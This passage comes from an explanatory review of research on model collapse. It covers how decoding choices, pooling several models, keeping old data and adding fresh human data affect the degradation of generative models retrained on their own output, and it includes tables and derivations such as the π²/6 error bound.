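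The theorems in the same article concern random draws, but the experiment used beam search, which returns the same text every time for a given model and prompt. The experiment therefore shows what happens when models learn from their predecessors' most probable continuations, and doesn't measure sampling loss.

Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that fine-tuned models show only early signs of collapse. They carried forward whichever model did best on human validation text, which probably softened the decline. They did not train larger models from scratch, citing the carbon emissions.

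### How much of the decline came from beam search

Drayson and colleagues ran a similar loop with each of the six decoding strategies. They used two small models, GPT-2 from 2019 and the more recent SmolLM2. In each round, they fine-tuned a new copy of the original model only on the previous model's 256-token continuations of Wikipedia passages. The table gives values for the first model and for the model after nine rounds. Diversity is a score out of 100 that falls when phrases recur within a text, and human text scores 88.8.

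| Decoding | GPT-2 perplexity | GPT-2 diversity | SmolLM2 perplexity | SmolLM2 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 → 82.7 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 13.4 → 90.2 | 7.0 → 3.0 |
| Beam search (5-way) | 29.3 → 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 13.4 → 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 |
| Pure sampling | 29.3 → 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 13.4 → 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 29.2 → 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 |
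| Top-k (k = 50) | 29.3 → 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 13.4 → 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 |
| Nucleus (95%) | 29.3 → 49.0 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 13.4 → 21.8 | 87.4 → 47.4 |

Greedy decoding and beam search did by far the most harm to perplexity. Drayson and colleagues call the resulting collapse unrealistic because hardly anyone uses these strategies for open-ended writing, and their later experiments omit both. They included beam search partly because Shumailov and colleagues had used it. OPT-125m would probably have declined more slowly with ordinary sampling, but results from two other models don't establish the exact difference.

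Both models lost about 70 percent of their diversity with temperature sampling at 0.9, a mild setting. For GPT-2, this setting also gave the lowest final perplexity of the six strategies, so a developer who compared them only by test loss would have chosen it despite the lost diversity.

Under pure sampling, SmolLM2 barely got worse, but GPT-2's perplexity doubled. GPT-2's text became more varied than human writing and lost nearly all resemblance to it. Its score on MAUVE, which compares generated with human text on a scale up to 100, fell from 90 to 7. The most likely explanation is model error. Pure sampling can pass on any token to which a model wrongly gives some probability, and GPT-2, an older and weaker model, makes more of these errors. Pure sampling therefore protects the tail of the distribution only if the model has learned that tail fairly accurately.

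### Several models instead of one

Different models make different errors, so a loop that pools their output might degrade more slowly. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with OPT-125m and GPT-2. They divided about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model and fine-tuned each copy on its own part. They then pooled and shuffled the copies' output and divided it again for the next round.

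A single model did best only when training lasted fewer than four rounds for OPT-125m or fewer than three for GPT-2. Over ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. The group of 16 started badly because each model had so little text to learn from, but it improved in later rounds. When Hodel and West ran OPT-125m for 20 rounds, the best number of models kept rising. Models with 350 million parameters collapsed faster when alone, which increased the groups' advantage.

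Hodel and West argue that dissimilar models can correct one another's errors. The advantage may also come partly from slower change, since a model with a sixteenth of the data takes about a sixteenth as many training steps per round. Their main experiments again used five-way beam search, but they report the same pattern at sampling temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. The groups consisted of copies of one small model trained on different text. Large models from competing companies may be more alike than these copies if they all train on much the same web pages.

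### Words, grammar and meaning

Different kinds of variety in text do not decline together. In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) measured three kinds in OPT-350M, a larger relative of OPT-125m. They trained six models in a row on each of three tasks: summarising news, completing the abstracts of scientific papers, and writing stories from a short prompt. Each model after the first was trained only on text from the previous model.

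Their lexical measure here is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct. For syntax, they represented each sentence's grammatical structure as a graph and computed the average distance between graphs. For meaning, they computed the average distance between numerical representations of the sentences' content. Each cell gives the scores for human text, the first model and the sixth model, in that order.

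| Task | Three-word sequences | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1 → 68.5 → 49.2 | 3.17 → 1.65 → 0.82 | 46.6 → 47.2 → 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0 → 48.3 → 29.5 | 4.52 → 3.80 → 4.10 | 40.4 → 39.4 → 37.1 |
| Stories | 70.6 → 44.2 → 38.6 | 4.84 → 4.23 → 1.96 | 43.7 → 41.4 → 42.5 |

Much of the loss happened in the first model, before any loop began. After that, phrasing became more uniform in all three tasks and sentence structure in two, but the range of meanings hardly changed. Guo and colleagues found that the sentences still covered varied subjects but followed less sensibly from one another.

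The abstracts show how a common feature can become exaggerated. Human authors in this field often end an abstract with a link to their code. By the fifth model, a single abstract could contain half a dozen such links, scattered through the text.

Guo and colleagues conclude that variety falls fastest in the most creative task. Their figures support this for syntactic variety, which fell 54 percent in stories between the first and sixth models. But variety in three-word sequences fell least in stories, by 13 percent, compared with 28 percent in news summaries and 39 percent in abstracts. The decoding settings may explain some of this, because they differed by task. Guo and colleagues used a nucleus sampling threshold of 10 percent and a temperature of 0.3 for news summaries, which is close to greedy decoding, and 90 percent and 0.7 for stories. They say that decoding influences diversity without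 determining it, but the later comparison by Drayson and colleagues casts doubt on that.

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) uses a simpler measure, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one output into another. Outputs grew more alike over the generations on this measure too, and faster when generated text made up more of the training data.

### Images that stay sharp while variety falls

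Image generators have settings that work much like temperature. Alemohammad and colleagues put them on a common scale, λ, where 1 means unbiased sampling and 0 means drawing only the most typical images. They measured variety by recall and quality by precision, an estimate of how many generated images could pass for real ones.

With unbiased sampling under replacement, precision and recall both fell. With biased sampling (λ = 0.7 for faces and 0.5 for handwritten digits), precision rose, but recall fell faster than with unbiased sampling. In a longer run with digits, the images were illegible after ten generations of unbiased sampling. At λ = 0.8, they still looked like proper digits, but the model produced essentially one version of each, and its recall was zero.

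In the height model, selection protects quality by limiting how far the average drifts. Drawing with λ = 0.8 multiplies the expected variance by 0.8 each generation, so the variance halves in about three generations. The average therefore settles much sooner, typically about 2 cm from the original 170 cm instead of 8 cm, so although everyone in the final town has the same height, that height is believable.

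Stronger selection does not protect quality indefinitely. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written prompts, on its own output for six rounds. They varied the guidance scale. At each step in making an image, the model computes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the scale multiplies the difference between them. High values make images match the prompt closely but reduce variety.

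Yoon and colleagues found that the guidance scale affected the speed of collapse more than any other setting they tested. At 7.5, a common choice, colours became saturated and repetitive patterns spread across the pictures. At 1.0, the pictures blurred until no structure was left. Collapse was slowest in between, at about 2.5 for drawings and handwriting and 1.5 for photographs. Alemohammad and colleagues had found that more guidance always sped up collapse, but Yoon and colleagues point out that the earlier study tested only scales from 1.0 to 2.0.

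### What diffusion models converge to

Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, start from random noise and remove it step by step. In practice, the process stops slightly early because the model's estimates become unstable as the last of the noise disappears, so every image keeps a trace of noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) proves that this trace is enough to make successive models drift away from the human data, even if each model learns perfectly and samples are unlimited.

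In their setting, a share α of every training set is fresh human data and the rest comes from the previous model. The models then approach a single limiting distribution:

p∞ = α · [S₁ + (1 − α)·S₂ + (1 − α)²·S₃ + …]

Here S₁ is the human distribution after one round of smoothing by leftover noise, S₂ after two rounds, and so on. With α = 0.2, 20 percent of the limit has gone through one round, 16 percent through two and 12.8 percent through three. The average number of rounds is 1/α, which is five here.

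Smoothing removes fine detail first. Khelifa and colleagues give a formula for when it merges the two peaks of a distribution. If the peaks lie at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the process stops at time 0.01, the formula predicts that they merge after 56 rounds of smoothing. With 20 percent fresh human data, less than one part in 100,000 of the distribution that training eventually settles into has gone through that many rounds, compared with more than half of it with 1 percent.

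As the share of human data approaches zero, the limit of a diffusion loop approaches pure noise, which has plenty of spread but no content. In the height model, by contrast, the spread shrinks to nothing. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that the accumulated drift disappears if developers stop the process later in each successive generation, so that the leftover noise approaches zero. This holds only for models that make no other errors. When a model also has estimation errors, the result stays within some distance of the ideal limit.

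A diffusion model can also lose variety by copying its training images. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) on a transition from generalization to memorization. A model that generalizes produces new images, while one that memorizes reproduces those in its training set. If the models in the loop start to memorize, the process becomes similar to resampling words, where items that miss one draw never return.

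### Predicting which rare cases vanish

Running many loops to find out whether a particular rare category survives takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues propose a forecast that needs less. Chance determines how many examples of the category enter each training set, and the probability of each count can be calculated exactly. How a given count affects a model's output is unknown, so they measure it by training many models for a single generation. They then chain the calculated probabilities and the measurements together to estimate the risk that the category disappears over six generations.

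A failure here means that a category's most typical examples have fallen below half their original share. For nine of ten kinds of model trained on simple two-dimensional data, the forecasts missed the observed failure rate by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For the tenth, a diffusion model with a faster sampling method, the error was 16.4 points, because the model's behaviour kept changing from one generation to the next, which a single-generation measurement cannot capture. The training sets in the main experiments held only 128 examples, so the forecasts remain untested at anything like commercial scale.

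Zhang and colleagues also ran the retraining loop on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and added random noise to some of the generated data before retraining. After six rounds, an automatic classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. The noise had pushed other items just across the classifier's boundary into the bag category and made the real bags less typical.

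### Who bears the loss

Shumailov and colleagues also warn that the loss of tails may fall hardest on marginalised groups. In Gizmodo's *AI Learning From Its Own Nonsense Might Just Self-Destruct, Experts Warn*, Shumailov says that models in the early stage begin "losing performance on minority data". Minority data are data that appear rarely in the training set, so they can include data about a large population that writes little online and may exclude data about a small group with many active writers.

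Selection is the greater threat to a small group because it lowers the group's expected share of the output. If a group started at one text in 20, like the rare outcome in the temperature example, ten generations at a temperature of 0.9 would reduce it to about one in 2,000. Real decoding works on tokens rather than groups, so the actual figure could be higher or lower, but the group's share would tend to fall in every run.

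There is less direct evidence on people than on digits and Wikipedia text. Zhang and colleagues cite *Fairness feedback loops*, by Wyllie and colleagues, as finding that training loops disproportionately reduce the representation of minority groups. Zhang and colleagues' result with the bags suggests that such a loss can be hard to detect. A developer who checks only how many generated faces or texts belong to a group could see a steady number while the group's most characteristic examples disappear.

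## What happens when old data are kept

Replacement removes rare cases permanently because each model is trained only on its predecessor's output. On the web, however, old pages usually stay online when new ones appear. Kazdan and colleagues cite a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who pointed out that nobody will replace the Mona Lisa or *The Lord of the Rings* with generated data. Schaeffer and colleagues call replacement highly unrealistic for the same reason, and add that the leading AI companies already hold large stores of human text. Training sets have also grown. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

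Under accumulation, the original data stay in the training set, but their share shrinks with every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues consider this a pessimistic scenario, since nobody filters the generated data or adds new human data. They tested whether the original data still help as their share falls.

### Experiments with text, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, which stand in for human data as the fixed original dataset. Each model produced a new dataset as large as TinyStories. The next model trained for one epoch, either on the new dataset alone or on the new dataset plus all earlier ones. The table shows the test loss on original stories.

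| Model | First model | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 4, accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

When new data replaced the old, the GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.91 by generation 10, and its perplexity rose from about 6 to 18. At a temperature of 0.3, the loss reached 9.85. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's usual vocabulary would score 10.8, so this one had learned almost nothing useful about the original stories. The largest Llama model, also trained with replacement, produced made-up words such as "possibilitant" by generation 8.

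Accumulation also gives later models more training data, which could explain the difference by itself. To test this, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models on datasets made up entirely of generated data that grew as fast as the accumulated pool. The GPT-2 model's loss at generation 4 was 2.18 in this control, compared with 2.39 under ordinary replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Extra data therefore accounted for about a third of the advantage, and keeping the old data accounted for the rest.

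The lower loss under accumulation does not mean that the generated stories were as good as the originals, because a fourth-generation model trains on four datasets' worth of text, and these models were still improving with more training. In a smaller version of the experiment, with a fifth of the stories, the first GPT-2 model had a loss of 2.56. Accumulation reduced this to 2.28 by generation 4. Training the first model for three epochs on the original stories reduced it further, to 1.99, with less training than the generation-4 model received.

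Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast in larger models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples from HelpSteer2, a dataset for training models to follow instructions. Over ten rounds, test loss rose when newly generated data replaced the old data, and stayed stable when the new data were added to the old.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained diffusion models on 40,000 three-dimensional shapes of drug-like molecules. When generated shapes replaced the earlier data, most of the damage came in the first round of training on them, and later rounds added little. When the generated shapes were instead added to the earlier data, the loss stayed roughly constant for all eight rounds.

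The results for faces were less favourable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs, to train a series of variational autoencoders. When each model's output replaced the old data, the models ended up generating one face over and over. When the output was added to the old data, the test loss still rose, though much more slowly. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared.

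However, when the same models compressed and rebuilt real photographs, they reproduced glasses and hats accurately. They could still represent these details but rarely generated them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues suspect that the details had come to occupy a smaller part of the space of codes that the models sample from.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study by Martínez and colleagues (2023), in which a different kind of image model deteriorated quickly even though old data were kept. This seemed to happen only when each round added twice as much generated data as the pool already held. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

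### Why the error stays bounded in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y from d inputs by multiplying each input by a weight and adding the results. Suppose the true weights are w\*, and each y also contains random noise with variance σ². A model fitted to T human examples finds

w₁ = w\* + e₁

where e₁ is the error that the noise causes. For independent inputs with a variance of 1, the expected squared size of this error is V = σ²d/(T − d − 1). With ten inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, V is 0.1.

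The first model then generates new values of y for the same inputs, with new noise. A model fitted only to these values finds w₁ plus another error, e₂. Under replacement, this continues, so after n generations

wₙ = w\* + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

The errors are independent and average zero, so the total expected squared error is the sum of their expected squares, nV, which grows in proportion to the number of generations. Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved this result, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues extended the method to accumulation.

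Under accumulation, the second model fits two equally large batches. The human batch alone would give w₁, and the generated batch alone would give w₁ + e₂. Since both batches have the same inputs, the combined fit is the average, w₁ + e₂/2. For the third model, the two old batches together give w₂ and the new batch gives w₂ + e₃. The old batches count twice as much, so the result is w₂ + e₃/3. Continuing in this way gives

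wₙ = w\* + e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

Squaring turns the factor 1/i into 1/i², so the expected squared error is

V · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many generations follow. In the example with V = 0.1, the error at n = 10 is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation.

The control with larger generated datasets falls between the other two cases. Its i-th model trains on i times as much data, so the expected square of the error it adds is V/i. After n models, the total is V(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n), which has no upper limit but grows only about as fast as the logarithm of n. The table gives all three errors as multiples of V.

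| Generation | Replacement | Larger generated datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit on generations | Infinite | Infinite | 1.645 |

Accumulating data limits new errors but does not repair old ones, because the first model's error e₁ keeps its full weight forever. Removing that error requires a continuing supply of fresh human data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) both give exact conditions for this supply.

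### How far the bound extends

Linear regression is very different from language modeling. The models in the proof generate only y values, and the inputs never change, so the tail of the input distribution cannot disappear.

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended the bound to exponential families, a large class of statistical models that includes the Gaussian, binomial and Poisson distributions. The extended bound also covers logistic regression, which resembles the final layer of many neural networks. With large samples, errors in all these models add up as they do in linear regression. Estimates from an accumulated pool are always at least as accurate as estimates from 6/π², or about 61 percent, of the original human data alone.

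Their theorem fixes the number of generations and lets the sample size grow without limit, so it does not cover a long series of models with modest samples. Barzilai and Shamir (2025) filled much of this gap in *When Models Don't Collapse*. They proved that for models whose probabilities change smoothly with their parameters, the error very probably stays close to that of the first model, even as the human share of the data approaches zero. The sample in each generation has to grow only slowly with the number of generations, in proportion to a power of that number's logarithm.

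This result depends on smoothness. Barzilai and Shamir also constructed models that learn human data very well but can collapse as soon as one batch of generated data is added to the pool. In their example, the first model gives a tiny probability, of order 1/n, to a region where the human data have none. Among n generated examples, at least one has a fixed chance of landing there. If one does, the second model can make the training data far more probable by putting an extremely narrow spike on that example, which the model family allows. It therefore puts a large share of its probability in the wrong place, even though the pool still contains all the human data.

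Barzilai and Shamir call these constructions artificial and think similar failures are unlikely in smooth models. They also expect neural networks to meet their conditions at least approximately. But the examples disprove the claim that keeping the old data is always enough to prevent collapse.

The π²/6 bound assumes batches of equal size, but models may add more text each year. Turgeman and Tirer prove that for Gaussians, the expected squared error of the mean never exceeds twice that of the first model, whatever the batch sizes. This is because larger batches have more influence but also less random error. If a batch of b examples joins a pool of N, it adds σ²b/(N + b)² to the expected squared error, which is less than σ²(1/N − 1/(N + b)). When these upper limits are summed over all generations, the intermediate terms cancel, so the added error is at most σ² divided by the size of the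 human sample, which is the first model's error.

### Bell curves that keep their width

The Gaussian case is a better test of whether variety survives, because the models also estimate the variance. Kazdan and colleagues simulated it for 100 generations with 100 random seeds, using 10 to 1,000 examples per generation and up to 100 dimensions. The mean drifted and the variance collapsed when new data replaced the old, but both soon stabilised when the data accumulated.

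They also calculated the limit for a single dimension. If every generation adds n examples, generation t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(nt²). For n = 10, the factors are 0.9, 0.975, 0.989 and so on, so most of the loss comes early. The product of all the factors is

sin(x)/x, where x = π/√n

The expected variance therefore settles at about 84 percent of the original for n = 10 and 98 percent for n = 100. The first generation loses variance because the proof divides by the number of examples when it estimates the variance. For large n, the total loss is about π²/6 divided by n, because the same sum of 1/t² appears. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding result for many dimensions.

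In the height model with 100 heights per generation, the expected final variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9.9 cm, compared with 10 cm in the original data. The average typically ends up about 1.3 cm from the original, slightly further than the first model's average, which is typically off by 1 cm.

However, the expected variance cannot rule out collapse in a typical run. When new data replace the old, it can stay constant while almost every run collapses, and the same could in principle be true despite the 98 percent figure.

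Within a single run with n = 100, a new batch's variance typically differs from the current model's by about 14 percent. When old data are kept, the t-th batch makes up only 1/t of the pool, so it changes the pooled variance by roughly 14/t percent. The squares of these steps have a finite sum, so the logarithm of the variance converges to a finite number, and the variance therefore settles at a positive value. This value is typically about 18 percent away from the original variance.

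Other work supports this conclusion. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2026) shows that the results hold in almost every run, not just on average, for both regression and Gaussians in any number of dimensions. Dey and Donoho likewise find that the fitted variance stays positive in their large-sample limit. Barzilai and Shamir prove a similar guarantee for smooth models, though a Gaussian with unknown variance narrowly fails one of their theorem's conditions.

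### Errors that always point the same way

These bounds depend on errors being as likely to be positive as negative. If every model instead makes the same small error b in the same direction, the i-th generation adds b/i under accumulation, and the total grows with the logarithm of n. Accumulation greatly slows the growth of such an error but doesn't stop it.

Kazdan and colleagues compared replacing old data with keeping them in kernel density estimation, a method that places a small bump on every data point and uses the average of the bumps as its model. Sampling from this model means picking a data point at random and shifting it slightly, so every generation widens the distribution. If the shifts have variance h², replacing old data adds 100h² to the variance over 100 generations, while keeping them adds only about 5h². The test loss still grows without limit when old data are kept, though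 very slowly.

Kazdan and colleagues prove that the spread stays finite if the bumps get narrower as the pool grows, which is standard practice. In some of their simulations, accumulation lowered the test loss at first because the generated points filled gaps between the human ones.

Selection causes systematic errors too. In the height model, suppose each new batch has only 80 percent of its model's variance. Ignoring chance, replacing old data leaves 13 percent of the variance after ten generations, whereas accumulating data leaves 67 percent. After 1,000 generations of accumulation, the variance is down to about 27 percent and still falling. Qiao and colleagues prove a general version of this for Gaussians when a filter keeps the outputs closest to a fixed target. Even though the pool keeps all its original data, the variance goes to zero at least as fast as some negative power of the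 number of generations.

### Accumulation with a fixed budget

Under full accumulation, each model takes more compute to train than the last. A fixed budget avoids this by training each model on a constant-size random sample of the pool. Kazdan and colleagues compared the fixed budget with replacement and full accumulation in five settings: fitting Gaussians, kernel density estimation, linear regression, training language models on TinyStories, and fine-tuning language models to follow instructions. In every setting, the fixed budget led to higher test loss than full accumulation and lower test loss than replacement. Loss usually levelled off under the fixed budget, whereas it usually kept rising under replacement.

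A loss that levels off in a simulation may still rise later. In March 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet proved a theory for this scheme. Dey and Donoho had simulated a million runs of 100 generations, in which models estimated the centre of a Gaussian by its median. The error seemed to stabilise, but they could not tell whether it had converged or was still growing very slowly. In 2026, Qiao and colleagues still described the evidence for the scheme as empirical.

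In the simplest case, each model estimates only the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, and its training sample is as large as each generated batch. Each new batch adds two random errors to the pool, one from drawing the batch and one from training the model that produced it on only part of the pool. Both errors are divided by the generation number when they enter the pool's average, so the sum of their squares over all generations is finite. The latest model adds one more error from its own random sample of the pool.

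For large samples, the expected squared error is 1.75 times the first model's in generation 2 and 2.65 times in generation 10. It levels off at π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93 times. The error therefore stays bounded under a fixed budget, but its limit is higher than the 1.645 times under full accumulation. The same calculation applies to the median in large samples, which suggests that Dey and Donoho's curve also levels off. The calculation does not extend to neural networks, and it assumes no systematic errors.

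### Rare cases behind a stable average

In the word model, keeping old data protects rare words. Suppose a word occurs once among n human words, and a perfect model generates n new words in each generation. Under replacement, the word has an 84 percent chance of being gone after ten generations. Under accumulation, its original copy stays in the pool, so later models can always generate it again. There is about a 5 percent chance that none of the first ten generated batches contains the word, and even then it keeps an eleventh of its original share of the pool.

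A fixed training budget gives weaker protection. If the word still makes up 1/n of the pool, each training sample has about a 37 percent chance of missing it. A model trained on such a sample cannot generate the word, but the word remains in the pool and may appear in the next model's sample.

Real models can lose rare cases even when the training data include them, as the disappearance of glasses from the generated faces shows. Average test loss is a poor way to detect this, especially for text. Suppose a tenth of a pool consists of human stories, and the generated rest contains no stories about sea voyages. A model that matches the pool perfectly will write about sea voyages only a tenth as often as the human source did. Its total loss on a real sea story rises by ln 10, or about 2.3. If the story has 200 tokens, that is only 0.012 per token, so the average loss would barely change even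 on a test set made up entirely of such stories.

This may help explain the result for the GPT-2 model whose predecessors had generated stories at a temperature of 0.3, which strongly favours likely words. Although such stories made up three quarters of its training data at generation 4, its test loss was 1.75, almost the same as with unbiased sampling. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not report a measure of how varied its own stories were.

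Schaeffer and colleagues expect future models to lose rare cases and even some common kinds of data, but they do not expect test loss to grow without limit. They say it is unclear how many of these cases and kinds will disappear, and how quickly. To find out, researchers would have to count what successive models generate.

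## How much fresh human data is enough

Adding fresh human data can restore a word that the original collection missed, which keeping the original data cannot do. Suppose each model trains on 10,000 newly drawn words, 1,000 of them from new human text, and the missing word makes up one in 10,000 human words. Each round then has about a 10 percent chance of including the word, so it returns after about ten rounds on average.

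### The ideal loop

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, worked out the simplest case in July 2026 in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*. The paper is mainly about models whose predictions change their future training data, as happens with video recommendations, and treats language models as one example.

For any given context (the text so far), let P\* be the human probabilities of the next token and Pₜ those of the model in round t. A share k of the next training set comes from this model, and the remaining 1 − k is fresh human text. With unlimited data and perfect fitting, the next model reproduces the mixture exactly:

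Pₜ₊₁ = (1 − k)·P\* + k·Pₜ

Subtracting P\* from both sides gives

Pₜ₊₁ − P\* = k·(Pₜ − P\*)

Each round therefore multiplies the gap between the model and human text by k. With 10 percent fresh data, k is 0.9, so 90 percent of the gap remains after one round, 35 percent after ten and 1 percent after 44. For example, if people follow "strong" with "tea" 30 percent of the time and the first model does so 50 percent of the time, the second model does so 48 percent of the time and the third 46.2 percent.

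The fresh share does not have to stay constant. Hardt proves that the gap closes if the fresh shares of all rounds add up to infinity, and that otherwise part of it remains forever, unless some round uses only human data. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have an infinite sum, and after 99 rounds they leave 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 99/100 of the gap, or 1 percent. Shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64, and half of the gap never closes. If all training sets are the same size, the condition means that the total amount of fresh human text must grow without limit, though it may grow more and more slowly.

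This loop assumes unlimited data and perfect fitting, so it can repair an existing gap but cannot introduce new errors. With no fresh data, k is 1 and the model does not change, so the calculation cannot describe sampling loss or model error. Hardt also assumes that every relevant context stays in the training data, which is not guaranteed if the loop loses rare text.

### Why a growing pool recovers slowly

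Models recover much more slowly when developers keep all earlier data. In Hardt's version of this scheme, the current model already matches the pool, so adding more of its output changes nothing, and only the fresh text moves the next model. If r fresh items arrive and the pool then holds N items, the gap is multiplied by 1 − r/N, so each fresh batch matters less as the pool grows.

If every round adds the same amount of data, and a fraction f of it is fresh, the gap shrinks roughly as t^(−f), where t is the number of rounds. The table shows the fraction of the gap that remains if the initial pool is as large as each later addition.

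| Fresh share of new data | Rounds | Training on the newest data only | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.004% | 94% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 10% | 1,000 | Practically none | 52% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.1% | 34% |
| 50% | 1,000 | Practically none | 3.6% |

If 10 percent of each round's new data is fresh human text, cutting the gap to a tenth of its size takes 22 rounds when old data is discarded and more than ten billion when it is kept. As the pool grows, each new batch changes it less, which limits both the harm from generated data and the benefit of new human text.

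Discarding old data looks better here only because the ideal loop has no sampling error. In a real loop, keeping old data also reduces sampling error, because the pool is larger.

### Finite samples

Consider a word with a human share p in a loop that discards old data and trains each model on n words. Each round multiplies the squared error in the word's share by k² and adds a new sampling error of about p(1 − p)/n. The two effects balance when the expected squared error is

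p(1 − p) / (n·(1 − k²))

With 10 percent fresh data, 1 − k² is 0.19. If each training set has 10,000 words, 1,000 of them human, the model's estimate of the word's share is about as accurate as one from 1,900 independent human words. The error no longer grows over the generations but doesn't vanish, because each one adds new sampling error.

A growing pool can remove this remaining error. Turgeman and Tirer studied a Gaussian model whose training pool starts as a human sample and grows each round by a batch of fresh human and generated examples, with no labels to tell them apart. For each round, they divided the expected number of fresh human examples by the size of the pool. The fitted curve converges to the human one exactly when these fractions add up to infinity. Hardt's condition for a growing pool is the same, although it applies to unlimited data and perfect fitting.

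The human share of new data can therefore approach zero, but only very slowly. With batches of constant size, a share of 1/ln(t + 2) in round t is enough, while 1/√t is not. The first is still 14 percent in round 1,000 and 7 percent in round one million, while the second falls to 3 percent and 0.1 percent. In Hardt's loop without old data, 1/√t would have been enough.

Convergence can also be too slow to be useful. Turgeman and Tirer find that if more than half of each batch is fresh human data, the squared error of the mean falls as 1/N, where N is the size of the pool. This is the same rate as with purely human data, although the error is larger. If the fresh share f is below one half, the squared error falls as N^(−2f), which is the square of the rate in Hardt's growing pool. Halving the squared error then takes 32 times as much data with 10 percent fresh examples, and about 10¹⁵ times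 as much with 1 percent.

The threshold is one half because inherited errors shrink as N^(−2f), while sampling errors shrink as 1/N. When f is below one half, the inherited errors shrink more slowly and so dominate.

Turgeman and Tirer simulated this with 20 human examples at the start and ten new examples per round. When 90 percent of the new data came from the model, the squared error of the estimated mean rose by 25 percent before it began to fall. By the time the pool held a million examples, about 100,000 of them human, the estimate was only about as accurate as one from 100 human examples. Using only the human examples would have made the effective sample size about a thousand times larger.

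Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Every run with fresh photographs improved on the first model's FID, and the run without them never did. But when generated images made up a large share of the new data, the FID stopped improving after a while, which the Gaussian theory does not predict. They suspect that their simple model and training procedure are the cause.

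### Models that make mistakes

An early stability result needs no fresh data at all. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop in which each model trains on the same n human examples plus λn examples from the latest model. They prove that, with unlimited samples, a model that starts close enough to the best one in its family will converge to it if

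λ·(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best available model and the human distribution. α measures how sharply the training objective peaks at the best model, and L measures how strongly the objective's curvature depends on the individual example. Even if the model family can match the human data exactly (ε = 0), λ must be below 1/2, so at least two thirds of the training data must be human.

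Bertrand and colleagues call this condition sufficient and leave open whether it is necessary. Schaeffer and colleagues describe it as sufficient but not necessary, and the ideal loop, where ε is 0 and data are unlimited, shows why. In that loop, each round multiplies a small error by λ/(1 + λ), which is the generated share of the training set. With equal amounts of human and generated data, λ is 1, so the error halves every round even though the condition fails.

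Their experiments also show that the condition can be too strict. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 was stable at every value of λ they tested, up to 1, but the same kind of model trained on photographs of faces was stable only when λ was below about 0.5. Xie and Hu likewise report that the safe share of generated data depends on the task.

Bertrand and colleagues show that, with finite samples, the models very probably stay within some distance of the best one, though the error from the original human sample remains. "Stable" here means the models stay near a good solution, which is weaker than recovering the whole human distribution.

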